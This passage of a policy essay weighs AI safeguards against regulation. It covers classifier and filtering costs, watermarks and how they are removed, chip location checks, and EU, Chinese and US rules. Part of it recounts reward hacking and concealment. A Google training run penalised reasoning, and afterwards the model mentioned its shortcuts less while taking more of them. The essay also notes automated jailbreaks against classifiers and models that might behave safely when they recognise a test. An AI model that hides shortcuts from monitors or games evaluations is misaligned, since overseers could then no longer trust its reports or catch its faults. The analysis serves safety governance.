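If the probe added 0.2% overhead to every conversation and passed 5% of them to the larger classifier, which added 20% to each, the total overhead would be 0.2% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.2%. Anthropic puts the actual overhead at about 1%. The system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

The 2026 paper compares systems by how many serious weaknesses attackers found per thousand attempts. This is fairer than a raw count because some systems faced many more attempts than others. The measure includes only attempts by users whose questions the classifier often refused, so casual visitors don't make a system look safer. A rule could use a measure like this, but the result would still depend on the attackers' skill.

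Attacks have also improved. In February 2026, AISI researchers reported the first fully automated method for finding universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The search triggered many warnings, so a company that watched for repeated warnings from the same account could still catch it.

### What the overheads cost in money

Suppose a company spends $100 million on computation to train a model and then $500 million a year on computation to serve it. These sums are illustrative. The filter from *Deep Ignorance* applies to the first and the classifiers to the second:

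| Safeguard | Overhead | Cost in year 1 | Total after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | 0.83% of training | $0.83 million | $0.83 million |
| Classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% of serving | $118.5 million | $355.5 million |
| Classifiers, 2026 | about 1% of serving | $5 million | $15 million |

If the service brought in $625 million a year and had no other costs, it would make a profit of $125 million without a safeguard. The 2025 classifiers would reduce that profit to $6.5 million, and the 2026 version would reduce it to $120 million. If a regulator had used the 2025 figure to judge whether screening was affordable, that judgment would have been badly out of date within a year.

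Unlike a training cost, a serving cost grows with every conversation. After two months, this company would have spent more on even the cheap classifiers than on the filter. A company with the same training budget but only $5 million a year in serving costs would pay $50,000 a year for the classifiers, so it would take more than 16 years to spend as much on them as on the filter. A developer that releases its model's weights may serve few users itself, but it can't make anyone else run its classifiers, so it has to pay for lasting protection during training.

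A company can add, adjust or switch off a classifier in an afternoon, but if it discovers after training that its filter missed something important or removed too much, it may have to spend much of the $100 million again. The 0.83% doesn't include this risk or the failed experiments that went into designing the filter. For a regulator, it helps that filtering is permanent, because an inspector who tests the finished model knows that the company can't later turn the filter off to save money.

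### Watermarks in text and images

Watermarks address a different kind of misuse, passing off AI-generated material as human work or as a real photograph. Some laws now require developers to mark such material. Google DeepMind's SynthID, the most widely deployed system, has separate methods for text and images.

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and drawing one at random. SynthID's text version draws several candidates and holds a knockout tournament among them. A secret key determines each candidate's scores, and the candidate with the higher score wins each round. The model might have chosen any of these candidates anyway, so readers shouldn't notice a difference. The detector uses the same key to check whether a text contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce.

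In a simplified version, each token has a hidden score of 0 or 1, and half the tokens in ordinary text score 1. Suppose 130 of 200 tokens do. The detector calculates how far this is from the expected 100:

z = (130 − 100) ÷ √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2

Ordinary text would reach that value only about once in 90,000 tries. But if someone rewrote the passage until 110 tokens scored 1, *z* would fall to 1.4, which ordinary text reaches about once in 13 tries. For the same reason, it is hard to identify short texts and answers that leave the model little choice of words, such as a list of capital cities.

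Companies can watermark AI-generated text with almost no loss of quality or speed. Google DeepMind researchers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally in a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. The method slowed the model by less than 1%. The researchers published the code, so other developers can use it.

Watermarks are weaker on robustness. For images, SynthID trains one neural network to make tiny changes to the pixels and a second to detect them. The mark is designed to survive cropping and compression, but a determined person can often damage such marks, and a thorough paraphrase can remove one from text. Anyone who runs an open-weight text model can leave out the tournament sampling that adds the watermark. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote something. The doubts Schuett and colleagues raised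 in 2024 about mandating tamper-proof watermarks still apply, but developers could meet a rule that required a given detection rate on unedited text of a given length. An inspector would need access to the key or to a detector provided by the company.

### Google's accident with written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use a second model to check that reasoning for signs of trouble, such as reward hacking. This is a mild, common form of misalignment in which a model gets a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, it might write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

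Google accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning during one small training run, which was not part of any product. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty meant for shortcuts also reached the reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The same report found that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

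A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would have caught about 89% of all shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, the number unmentioned would have risen from 112 to about 459.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that run the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them. The evidence comes from one company's analysis of one small run, and other developers would need to repeat it on large models.

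The result supports prohibiting developers from penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Companies could comply without inventing anything and with almost no extra computation. Checking compliance would be harder, because a company can apply the penalty by accident, as Google's engineers did. An inspector could not rely on a company's promise and would need to see the training code and records. The prohibition would not by itself stop a model from taking shortcuts, but it would keep more of them visible.

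### How far each result reaches

The methods differ in the risks they address and in how close the tests came to real use:

| Method | Risk | Scale of the test | Weights | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Misuse of knowledge | Small (6.9 billion parameters) | Open or closed | Non-profit and government researchers, who published the models |
| Moonshot's later cuts | Misuse for hacking | Near the frontier (about 3 trillion parameters) | Open | Moonshot; governments tested only the finished models |
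| Classifiers | Misuse | Frontier, in live service | Closed | Anthropic, paid outside attackers and AISI |
| Text watermarks | Hidden AI origin | Live service | Mainly closed | Google DeepMind, in a peer-reviewed paper |
| Not penalising reasoning | Misalignment, by keeping it visible | One small run | Open or closed | Google |

Classifiers come closest to what a regulator would need for a performance standard. They have worked in a real service, their costs are known, and outsiders have tried to break them. But the figures come from one company with an unusually large safety staff. Google DeepMind has built similar probes for its Gemini models, which suggests that other large developers could do the same. Safeguards for open-weight models are further from meeting a regulator's needs.

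### Risks without a costed method

None of these methods can show that a model lacks goals its developers did not intend, or reduce the chance of such goals by a known amount at a known cost. Filters and classifiers work because people can list dangerous subjects in advance. A model might pursue unintended goals through ordinary work, such as writing code or managing files, where no single subject would reveal them.

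Training data might eventually help here too. The *Singapore Consensus* cites evidence that training data shapes a model's tendencies as well as its knowledge, including 2026 work by Tice and colleagues. They trained models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* and added documents in which AI systems behave well. The share of misaligned answers on their test fell from 45% to 9%. That is a large effect from a fairly cheap change, but the researchers asked models what they would do in written scenarios and did not observe them doing long tasks with real tools.

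Better tests would solve only part of this problem. Researchers can trust a low score on a biology test if they have tried hard to draw out the model's knowledge. They can't trust a low score on a test for unintended goals in the same way, because a model that has such goals and recognises the test may behave exactly as a safe model would. Until researchers can tell such a model from a safe one, they can measure an alignment method's costs but not how much risk it removes.

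Developers' public commitments partly reflect this difficulty. In November 2026 Cheng noticed that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out some of the company's highest-priority safety goals, had no goal for alignment. Anthropic does a lot of alignment research, so the reason may be that it is much easier to promise a better classifier by a certain date than a measured reduction in unintended goals.

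## Whether AI rules have followed working methods

AI laws are only a few years old, but there are now enough to test premise 1, that doubt about feasibility holds back specific rules, and premise 3, that lawmakers respond to a demonstration with a specific rule. For example, the EU, California and China each adopted a rule on labelling AI-generated content between June 2024 and March 2025, when labelling techniques worked but still had obvious weaknesses.

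### Marking "as far as this is technically feasible"

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may also take account of cost and the state of the art.

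The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no such duty, and negotiators added it in 2023. By then an industry coalition, C2PA, had published a standard for attaching signed information about a file's origin, and Google had begun to watermark images. Text watermarking was further behind. Google DeepMind published its live test of text watermarks in October 2024, after the Act had come into force.

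Doubt about feasibility therefore softened this rule's wording but didn't stop the rule. The qualifying phrase also lets the duty become stricter without a new vote. In 2023 a provider could have argued that nobody had watermarked text in a large live service without making the answers worse. Google's test made that argument much weaker, but a regulator or court still has to decide that it no longer excuses providers.

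The detail came later, in a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting from September 2025, with more than 187 participants, and the code was published on 10 June 2026. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that the code separates mandatory measures from recommended and optional ones, although the mandatory measures bind only companies that sign.

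IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, describes the code's main measures. Signatories use signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark together, and may also keep fingerprints or logs of what their systems produce. They must give the public a free way to check whether content came from their system. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC says only C2PA meets the criteria for the metadata, which makes that measure close to a design standard.

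IPTC also says that no existing solution has all four qualities listed in the Act. Interoperability is a clear gap, since someone checking a suspicious picture has to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, either by adopting a shared standard that sends the query to the right detector or by putting a public marker in the content that points to it. This requirement is a small instance of technology-forcing in a code that otherwise follows what companies can already do.

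CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that 190 organisations signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) links Google's decision to its existing work on SynthID and C2PA, so the company had little to lose by signing. A company that already pays for a safeguard, like SawStop, may be glad to see its competitors pay too, but a signature alone doesn't show why a company signed.

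The duty to mark AI-generated content has applied since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, as the rules took effect, Anthropic set out how it would mark Claude's text. It also reports that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

For open-source systems, the AI Act's marking duty requires more than watermarking can ensure. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't extend to this duty, but anyone who runs an open-weight text model can leave out the watermark.

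### Labels in China and California

China wrote the most precise rules. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) summarises measures in force since September 2025 that require explicit labels on specified content and an identifier in the file's metadata, and forbid malicious removal of the labels. A compulsory national standard issued alongside them requires the lettering on an image to have a height of at least 5% of the image's shorter side.

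The Chinese measures require captions and metadata fields, which any competent programmer can add, so these requirements didn't depend on a breakthrough. The measures only encourage watermarks, which are harder. In January 2023, well before the large tests of text watermarking, China began requiring prominent labels on synthetic content that could mislead the public.

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. The law leaves out text, where marking methods were weakest. A 2025 amendment delayed the law's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules.

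All three governments acted after at least a partial demonstration, and each required less where evidence that the methods worked was lacking. China encouraged watermarks without requiring them, California dropped text from its requirements, and the EU kept text but added a qualification. This supports a modest form of premise 3, that the available techniques influence what a rule requires, but it doesn't show that they caused any government to legislate.

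### Safeguards that EU texts name

The EU published a separate code for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model. The code's safety chapter gives examples of mitigations, including filtering training data, screening inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it to a few vetted users first.

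Developers already used all of these in 2025, but the same list includes techniques for giving high-assurance, quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, which no frontier developer had shown it could provide for its own models. Being listed is therefore poor evidence that a method works. The code also calls for safeguards that withstand deliberate attack but doesn't specify how many attacks they must withstand, so it doesn't set a performance standard.

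The best figures on the overhead of these methods came out too late to influence the code. *Deep Ignorance* appeared a month after it, and Anthropic published its figure of 1% overhead for classifiers in 2026. Supervisors can still use such results when they interpret the duty.

That interpretation has begun. Uuk reports that the Commission's AI Office met signatories in July 2026 to discuss "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a developer might lower its safeguards if competitors deployed unsafe models. The Office said developers could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with suitable evidence and procedures. The clauses have the same weakness as Moonshot's comparison with a rival model, because the acceptable level of risk depends partly on the least careful competitor.

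In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the European Union's AI Act to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers tools made for that purpose. It also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

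The regulation's recitals, which explain how to read it, list data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection as possible measures. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers have to consider foreseeable ways to bypass the safeguards, but only those that don't require "significant technical modification". That limit matters for open-weight models, because further training can remove many of their protections.

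In this case the techniques existed before the ban, but the recitals cite the spread of "nudification" apps as the reason for its timing. The harm created the demand for a ban, and the existing techniques made it possible to ban careless providers without banning image generators altogether.

### Checking where a chip is

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have tried to get round them. A location check could help find diverted chips. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne (2024) proposed checking a chip's location by how long it takes to answer a message.

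A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. Delaying or relaying the reply can only make the chip look further away. Making it look closer would require extracting the chip's secret key.

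Members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips before export, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" at the time. The department would then study stronger mechanisms. Bill Foster, a congressman and physicist who backed the idea, argued that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology.

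In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. This was good evidence that the method was possible and cheap, since it used features the chips already had. It was much weaker evidence that the method could be used for enforcement, because customers could choose whether to install the software, and a smuggler would not.

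The design was therefore published first, followed by a bill and then a product from Nvidia, the company the bill would mainly affect. Nvidia had reasons not to want a mandate. It publicly opposed building "kill switches" and backdoors into chips, and in July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged tracking risks. Even if the check is proven to work, a rule that bound Nvidia but not Huawei could cost Nvidia sales in any country where buyers distrusted American monitoring.

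### High-risk duties that waited for standards

The clearest official support for premise 1 comes from the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps control medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to turn these duties into technical specifications but fell far behind schedule.

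In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties, citing the late standards as a main reason. It argued that keeping the original date would have significantly raised compliance costs.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

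Companies already knew how to keep logs or assign a person to review decisions. The main thing missing was technical documentation of which logs and how much review an inspector would accept. According to the regulation, governments that hadn't set up authorities and procedures for checking compliance were also to blame. Another safety technique would not have solved either problem.

Political pressure could also explain the timing of the delay. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission was trying to reduce regulation to make European industry more competitive. The standards were indeed missing, but their absence also provided a respectable reason for a delay that many companies wanted anyway.

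In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. Legislators dropped that trigger and kept fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The Commission's version resembled California's two-device law of 1960 and would have created a similar incentive to delay. Many of the experts who write European standards work for companies that must comply with them. Under the trigger, slow drafting would have postponed their employers' duties, at least until the backstop. With fixed dates, those employers need the standards in time. But if the drafts are late again, companies will have a strong case for another postponement, much as carmakers did in the 1970s.

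### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that companies would have to follow guidance that industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had not yet produced. Her objection was about feasibility, and it had some force, because an auditor can't easily judge a safety protocol when nobody has agreed what a good one contains.

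Governor Gavin Newsom gave other reasons when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them, which could give the public a false sense of security. Large AI companies and prominent Democrats had also opposed the bill. Opponents included the lack of standards among their objections, but better standards might not have prevented the veto.

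Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report strongly emphasized transparency. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Since January 2026, the law has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It sets no minimum for what the framework must achieve.

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which leading companies were already doing. Anthropic published one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. By 2025 nobody could seriously say that publishing a framework was impossible or ruinously expensive. The companies had not shown what level of safety a framework could guarantee, and the law doesn't require any particular level.

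### Restrictions before criteria

Events in Washington in 2026 better fit the rival explanation, that incidents and politics determine AI rules. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking ability. In June, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's models of that class and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules.

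ARI calls the result a "de facto" licensing scheme. Its August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, adds that the administration was regularly blocking releases on "unspecified criteria". If so, no developer could have known which safeguard would satisfy the government. To intervene, officials needed only a worrying capability and enough influence over the companies. A proven safeguard might have led to a quicker release, but it did not prompt the intervention.

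On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

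The accord thus fixed dates before anyone had published the standards. Unlike the 1970 car law, it was voluntary to sign and set no measurable limit. It also depends on suitable auditors being available, but ARI had argued months earlier that an independent market for such checks did not yet exist and would probably take time to develop. The companies can hire auditors by 31 December, but it is less clear what those auditors will measure in January.

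Developers are also trying to write the law themselves. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

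ARI's blueprint reverses the sequence in an emergency. The government's order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The two drafts disagree about who should bear the risk while the facts are uncertain, as EPA and the court did in *International Harvester*, and neither draft's answer depends on how well a particular safeguard performs.

### Adequate practices or flexible duties

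ARI's main complaint in August was that "no law on the books and no proposal on offer" required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It acknowledged that California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier AI laws, but those laws let companies define safety for themselves. It also said that each of the three leading developers had weakened or worked around its own commitments over the previous two years.

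This is largely fair as a description of American statutes but too sweeping for Europe. The AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful models to mitigate systemic risks, and the new ban on intimate images uses the word "adequate". The European duties are principles, though, so a company and a regulator can still disagree about how much mitigation is enough.

There is a serious case for flexible duties. Schuett and colleagues argued in 2024 that the risks were too poorly understood for detailed rules, and later developments partly support this. For example, a rule based on the cost of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would have been out of date within a year. A fixed test can also become less useful once developers know how to pass it.

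Flexibility is most useful when someone outside the company can judge the result. If a developer writes and interprets its own framework, and can rewrite it when a deadline approaches, a vague duty constrains it little more than a promise would. ARI therefore wants the government to set minimum standards, test models itself and inspect safety practices, with a standing team like the one the Federal Reserve uses for large banks. The regulator would update the standards regularly, and the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

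ARI writes that "Proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it." If a developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require more of everyone at the next review. Technical requirements could change as the science improved, but the margin of safety could never fall below the previous level.

This would write premise 3 into law and bring the ratchet effect, since companies might hide progress that could lead to stricter requirements. ARI would also draw its standards partly from companies' published commitments, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Its inspectors might reduce the problem by finding good practices that a company hadn't advertised, but they could do less about research that a company decided never to start.

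### How specific the rules are

Prabhakar and colleagues offer a way to compare these texts with a framework that scores national AI policies from 1 to 5 on many separate questions. For the specificity of safety standards, a policy scores 1 if it contains none, 2 if they are vague or left for later, 3 if some are specific but incomplete, 4 if they are clear and fairly detailed, and 5 if they are comprehensive. On a separate scale for legal force, a voluntary code scores 2, a binding regulation 4 and a broad statute 5. An item is marked "not scorable" if the evidence is too thin for a judgement.

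The table applies both scales to single rules, but Prabhakar and colleagues designed them for a country's whole set of policies. The fit is therefore imperfect, and another grader could easily set several grades a point higher or lower.

| Rule | Specificity | Legal force | When a demonstration came |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | 5 | 4 | First; labels and metadata were routine |
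| California's AI Transparency Act | 4 | 4 | First for metadata, incomplete for durable marks |
| EU marking duty | 3 | 5 | First for images, later for text |
| EU marking code | 4 | 2 | First, except for interoperability |
| EU general-purpose AI code, safeguards | 3 | 2 | First for filters, none for guarantees |
| EU ban on intimate-image systems | 3 | 5 | First, but the harm set the timing |
| Chip Security Act, as introduced | 3 | 4 | Design first, Nvidia's software later |
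| EU high-risk duties | 3 | 5 | Missing standards were the stated reason for delay |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 | None | Missing standards were one objection |
| SB 53 | 2 | 4 | First for publishing frameworks, none for adequacy |
| June 2026 release restrictions | Not scorable | Not scorable | No visible part |
| White House accord | 2 | 2 | No visible part |

The most specific rules are about labels, for which working techniques already existed. This is consistent with premise 3, but regulators might have written precise rules for labels even if the techniques had been less mature, because an inspector can see whether a file has a label but can't tell whether a model is safe by looking at it.

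Detailed rules in the EU also tend not to be legally binding. The details on marking are in a voluntary code, while the binding statute sets only general requirements. Better watermarks probably influenced the code, but they did not change the statute.

No rule in the table on dangerous capabilities sets a numerical level that a safeguard must reach, even though there are now published results for cheap data filters and classifiers. This is only weak evidence against premise 3 so far, because the main cost figures for these safeguards are less than two years old, and SawStop waited much longer than that for a proposed rule.

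The framework's question about technical feasibility would mislead anyone who used it to judge technology-forcing laws. The score is 5 when current or near-future technology can meet every requirement, and 1 when companies largely can't comply. Taken alone, the question therefore favors laws that require only what companies can nearly do already. The car exhaust limits that Congress passed in 1970 would have scored badly, despite what they achieved. The question would rarely change a ranking, though, because it makes up less than 1% of a country's total under the default weights (0.20 × 1/6 × 1/4 ≈ 0.8%).

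## How alignment researchers can produce evidence that regulators can use

AI regulators that want to set a numerical limit for safeguards are in roughly the same position as California's air regulator in 2014, which wanted a much stricter emissions limit for truck engines when no diesel on sale came near meeting it. The regulator paid a laboratory to build an engine that did. The programme is probably the closest precedent for a demonstration designed from the start to support a rule.

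### The engine that California commissioned

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help to form smog. From 2010 a new heavy truck engine could emit no more than 0.20 grams of NOx per brake horsepower-hour, a unit of the work an engine does. That was 90% below the previous limit. But Webb explains in *Evaluating Technologies and Methods to Lower Nitrogen Oxide Emissions* that California was still projected to miss national air quality standards even if every truck in the state complied.

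The California Air Resources Board (CARB) therefore asked Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit laboratory in Texas, to aim for 0.02 grams, another 90% cut. According to *CARB Low NOX Stage 3 Program*, the engine also had to avoid burning more fuel, because greenhouse gas limits for trucks were tightening. The catalysts that remove NOx work only when hot, and a truck in slow traffic produces cool exhaust, but the laboratory could not take the easiest solution of burning extra fuel to heat it. Its first diesel design needed new catalysts and an extra source of heat. An earlier paper on the same work, *CARB Low NOx Stage 3 Program* (2020), calls that design complicated and notes that it increased greenhouse gas emissions.

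The laboratory then developed a test cycle for slow, lightly loaded driving, which official tests largely missed (Sharp, 2020, *Heavy-Duty Engine Low-Load Emission Control Calibration*). For the last stage, the engineers modified a 2017 production engine. They added a catalyst close to the engine and shut off some of the cylinders at low load, which made the others work harder and kept the exhaust hot. They aged the catalysts with heat and oil residues to simulate 435,000 miles, the distance over which the law then required a heavy engine to stay within its emission limits. Afterward, the engine still emitted close to 0.02 grams on the standard test.

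A single prototype is of little use for estimating the price of a production engine, so CARB commissioned a separate cost study that surveyed engine makers and parts suppliers. CARB estimated that its rule would add roughly $8,500 to the price of the heaviest diesel trucks by 2031. The manufacturers' estimates were several times higher, largely because the rule also made them guarantee the equipment for longer. Tests of the prototype could not settle that dispute, because nobody knew how often the new parts would fail across thousands of trucks.

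In August 2020 CARB's board approved limits of 0.05 grams from the 2024 model year and 0.02 from 2027. The laboratory's final report, *Further Development and Validation of Technologies to Lower Oxides of Nitrogen Emissions* (Sharp 2021), came out eight months later, but CARB had included a summary of the key findings in an appendix to its proposal. CARB could also cite a natural gas engine that had met an optional 0.02 standard in December 2017 and gone on sale the following March, according to Energize Innovation's *Low NOx 12-Liter Natural Gas Engine Development*.

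EPA continued the ageing tests to the equivalent of 800,000 miles, found that emissions rose above 0.02 grams, and in 2022 chose a national limit of 0.035 grams from 2027. CARB agreed in 2023 to match that limit, and in return the truck makers promised to follow California's rules even if a court struck them down. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled the federal waiver that California needed to enforce its truck rule, a decision that did not depend on any finding about the engine. California and ten other states sued the same day, and in August four truck makers went to court to get out of their promise.

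### A checklist for an AI method

The California Air Resources Board chose the target and the fuel constraint, and had the laboratory age the parts before anyone drew conclusions. AI safety researchers, by contrast, usually choose their own tests and stop when the paper is finished.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines technical AI governance as a field of technical analysis and tools that support the governing of AI. It sorts the field's problems by what a government has to do, such as assess a model, get access to it or verify a developer's claim, and by whether the object is data, computing hardware, a model or its deployment. A safeguard with an estimated cost falls mostly under what the paper calls operationalization, which means turning a goal into something engineers can carry out. But a regulator can use the safeguard only if the methods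 for assessment and verification also work.

The truck programme and the pollution cases suggest nine things that a demonstration should supply:

1. A defined harm and a test procedure. "Makes agents safer" gives a rule-writer nothing to measure. "Reduces the share of runs in which an agent tampers with its own tests" does, provided that a stranger could run the test from the published description.
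2. The size of the effect, with its uncertainty. Researchers should run the same model with and without the safeguard and give a confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.
3. Capability loss and over-refusal. The same two versions should attempt ordinary tasks, and also harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It is best to fix the largest acceptable loss before the experiment, as CARB did with fuel.
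4. Cost at several model sizes. Any two points fit a straight line, so researchers need at least a third size before they can check an extrapolation. One-off costs and recurring costs should appear separately.
5. Durability under later training. This corresponds to ageing the catalysts. A useful figure is how much further training, at what price, brings back half of the ability that the safeguard removed. Researchers should also check the safeguard after a routine product update, because a developer can weaken it by accident.
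6. Independent replication. A second team should get a similar effect on another company's model without help from the inventors.
7. Licence and availability. The report should name any patents, the code and data a newcomer would need, and the price of each.
8. A way for an inspector to verify use. Researchers should describe what an inspector would ask to see and how a dishonest developer might fake it. A test on the finished model is simplest. If no such test exists, the inspector needs training records that the developer can't rewrite later.
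9. Known failures. Opponents of a rule will find them anyway, as they did at Boundary Dam, and a failure that the researchers concealed would do more damage than one they explained.

Showing that a safeguard rarely fails takes more trials than people tend to expect. If a safeguard withstands *n* independent attempts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. A claim of "under 1%" therefore needs about 300 attempts without a failure, and a claim of "under 0.1%" needs about 3,000. This calculation assumes that future attempts will resemble the tested ones, but attackers have good reason to try something else.

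Items 4 and 7 interact, because a one-off cost weighs most on a small company:

cost as a share of the computing budget = recurring overhead + (one-off cost ÷ computing budget)

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million to set up and 1% of a developer's computation budget to run. A developer that spends $500 million a year on computation would pay 1.2% of that in the first year. A developer that spends $5 million would pay 21%. A paper that reported only the 1% would lead a regulator to greatly underestimate the cost to small developers.

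*Deep Ignorance* meets more of these conditions than most papers do. Its models are published, it measures the overhead of filtering, and it states plainly what filtering can't do. It still lacks results at several model sizes and a replication by an independent team.

### What a developer's risk report leaves out

Evidence about misalignment mostly comes from the developers, and it looks very different from an engine test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out an argument in numbered claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or abilities they could use without being noticed. Another is that undetected misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely". Critics can therefore challenge one claim at a time.

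METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the misalignment section that October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. But in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), unlike Anthropic, attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

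To write a rule, regulators need to know why the risk is low. They can require a filter if that is what keeps it low. But if the risk is low only because the models' capabilities are weak, there is nothing to require, and the finding stops being reassuring as the models improve.

The review also shows how hard items 6 and 8 of the checklist are to meet. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions changed during that process. Still, some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator with only the public report would therefore have formed too favourable a view.

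METR had more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That reason is plausible, but it is also the one companies have always given for keeping technical data from regulators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a well-informed reviewer and the developer can disagree about whether a model has crossed the developer's threshold, the threshold is too vague to put in a rule.

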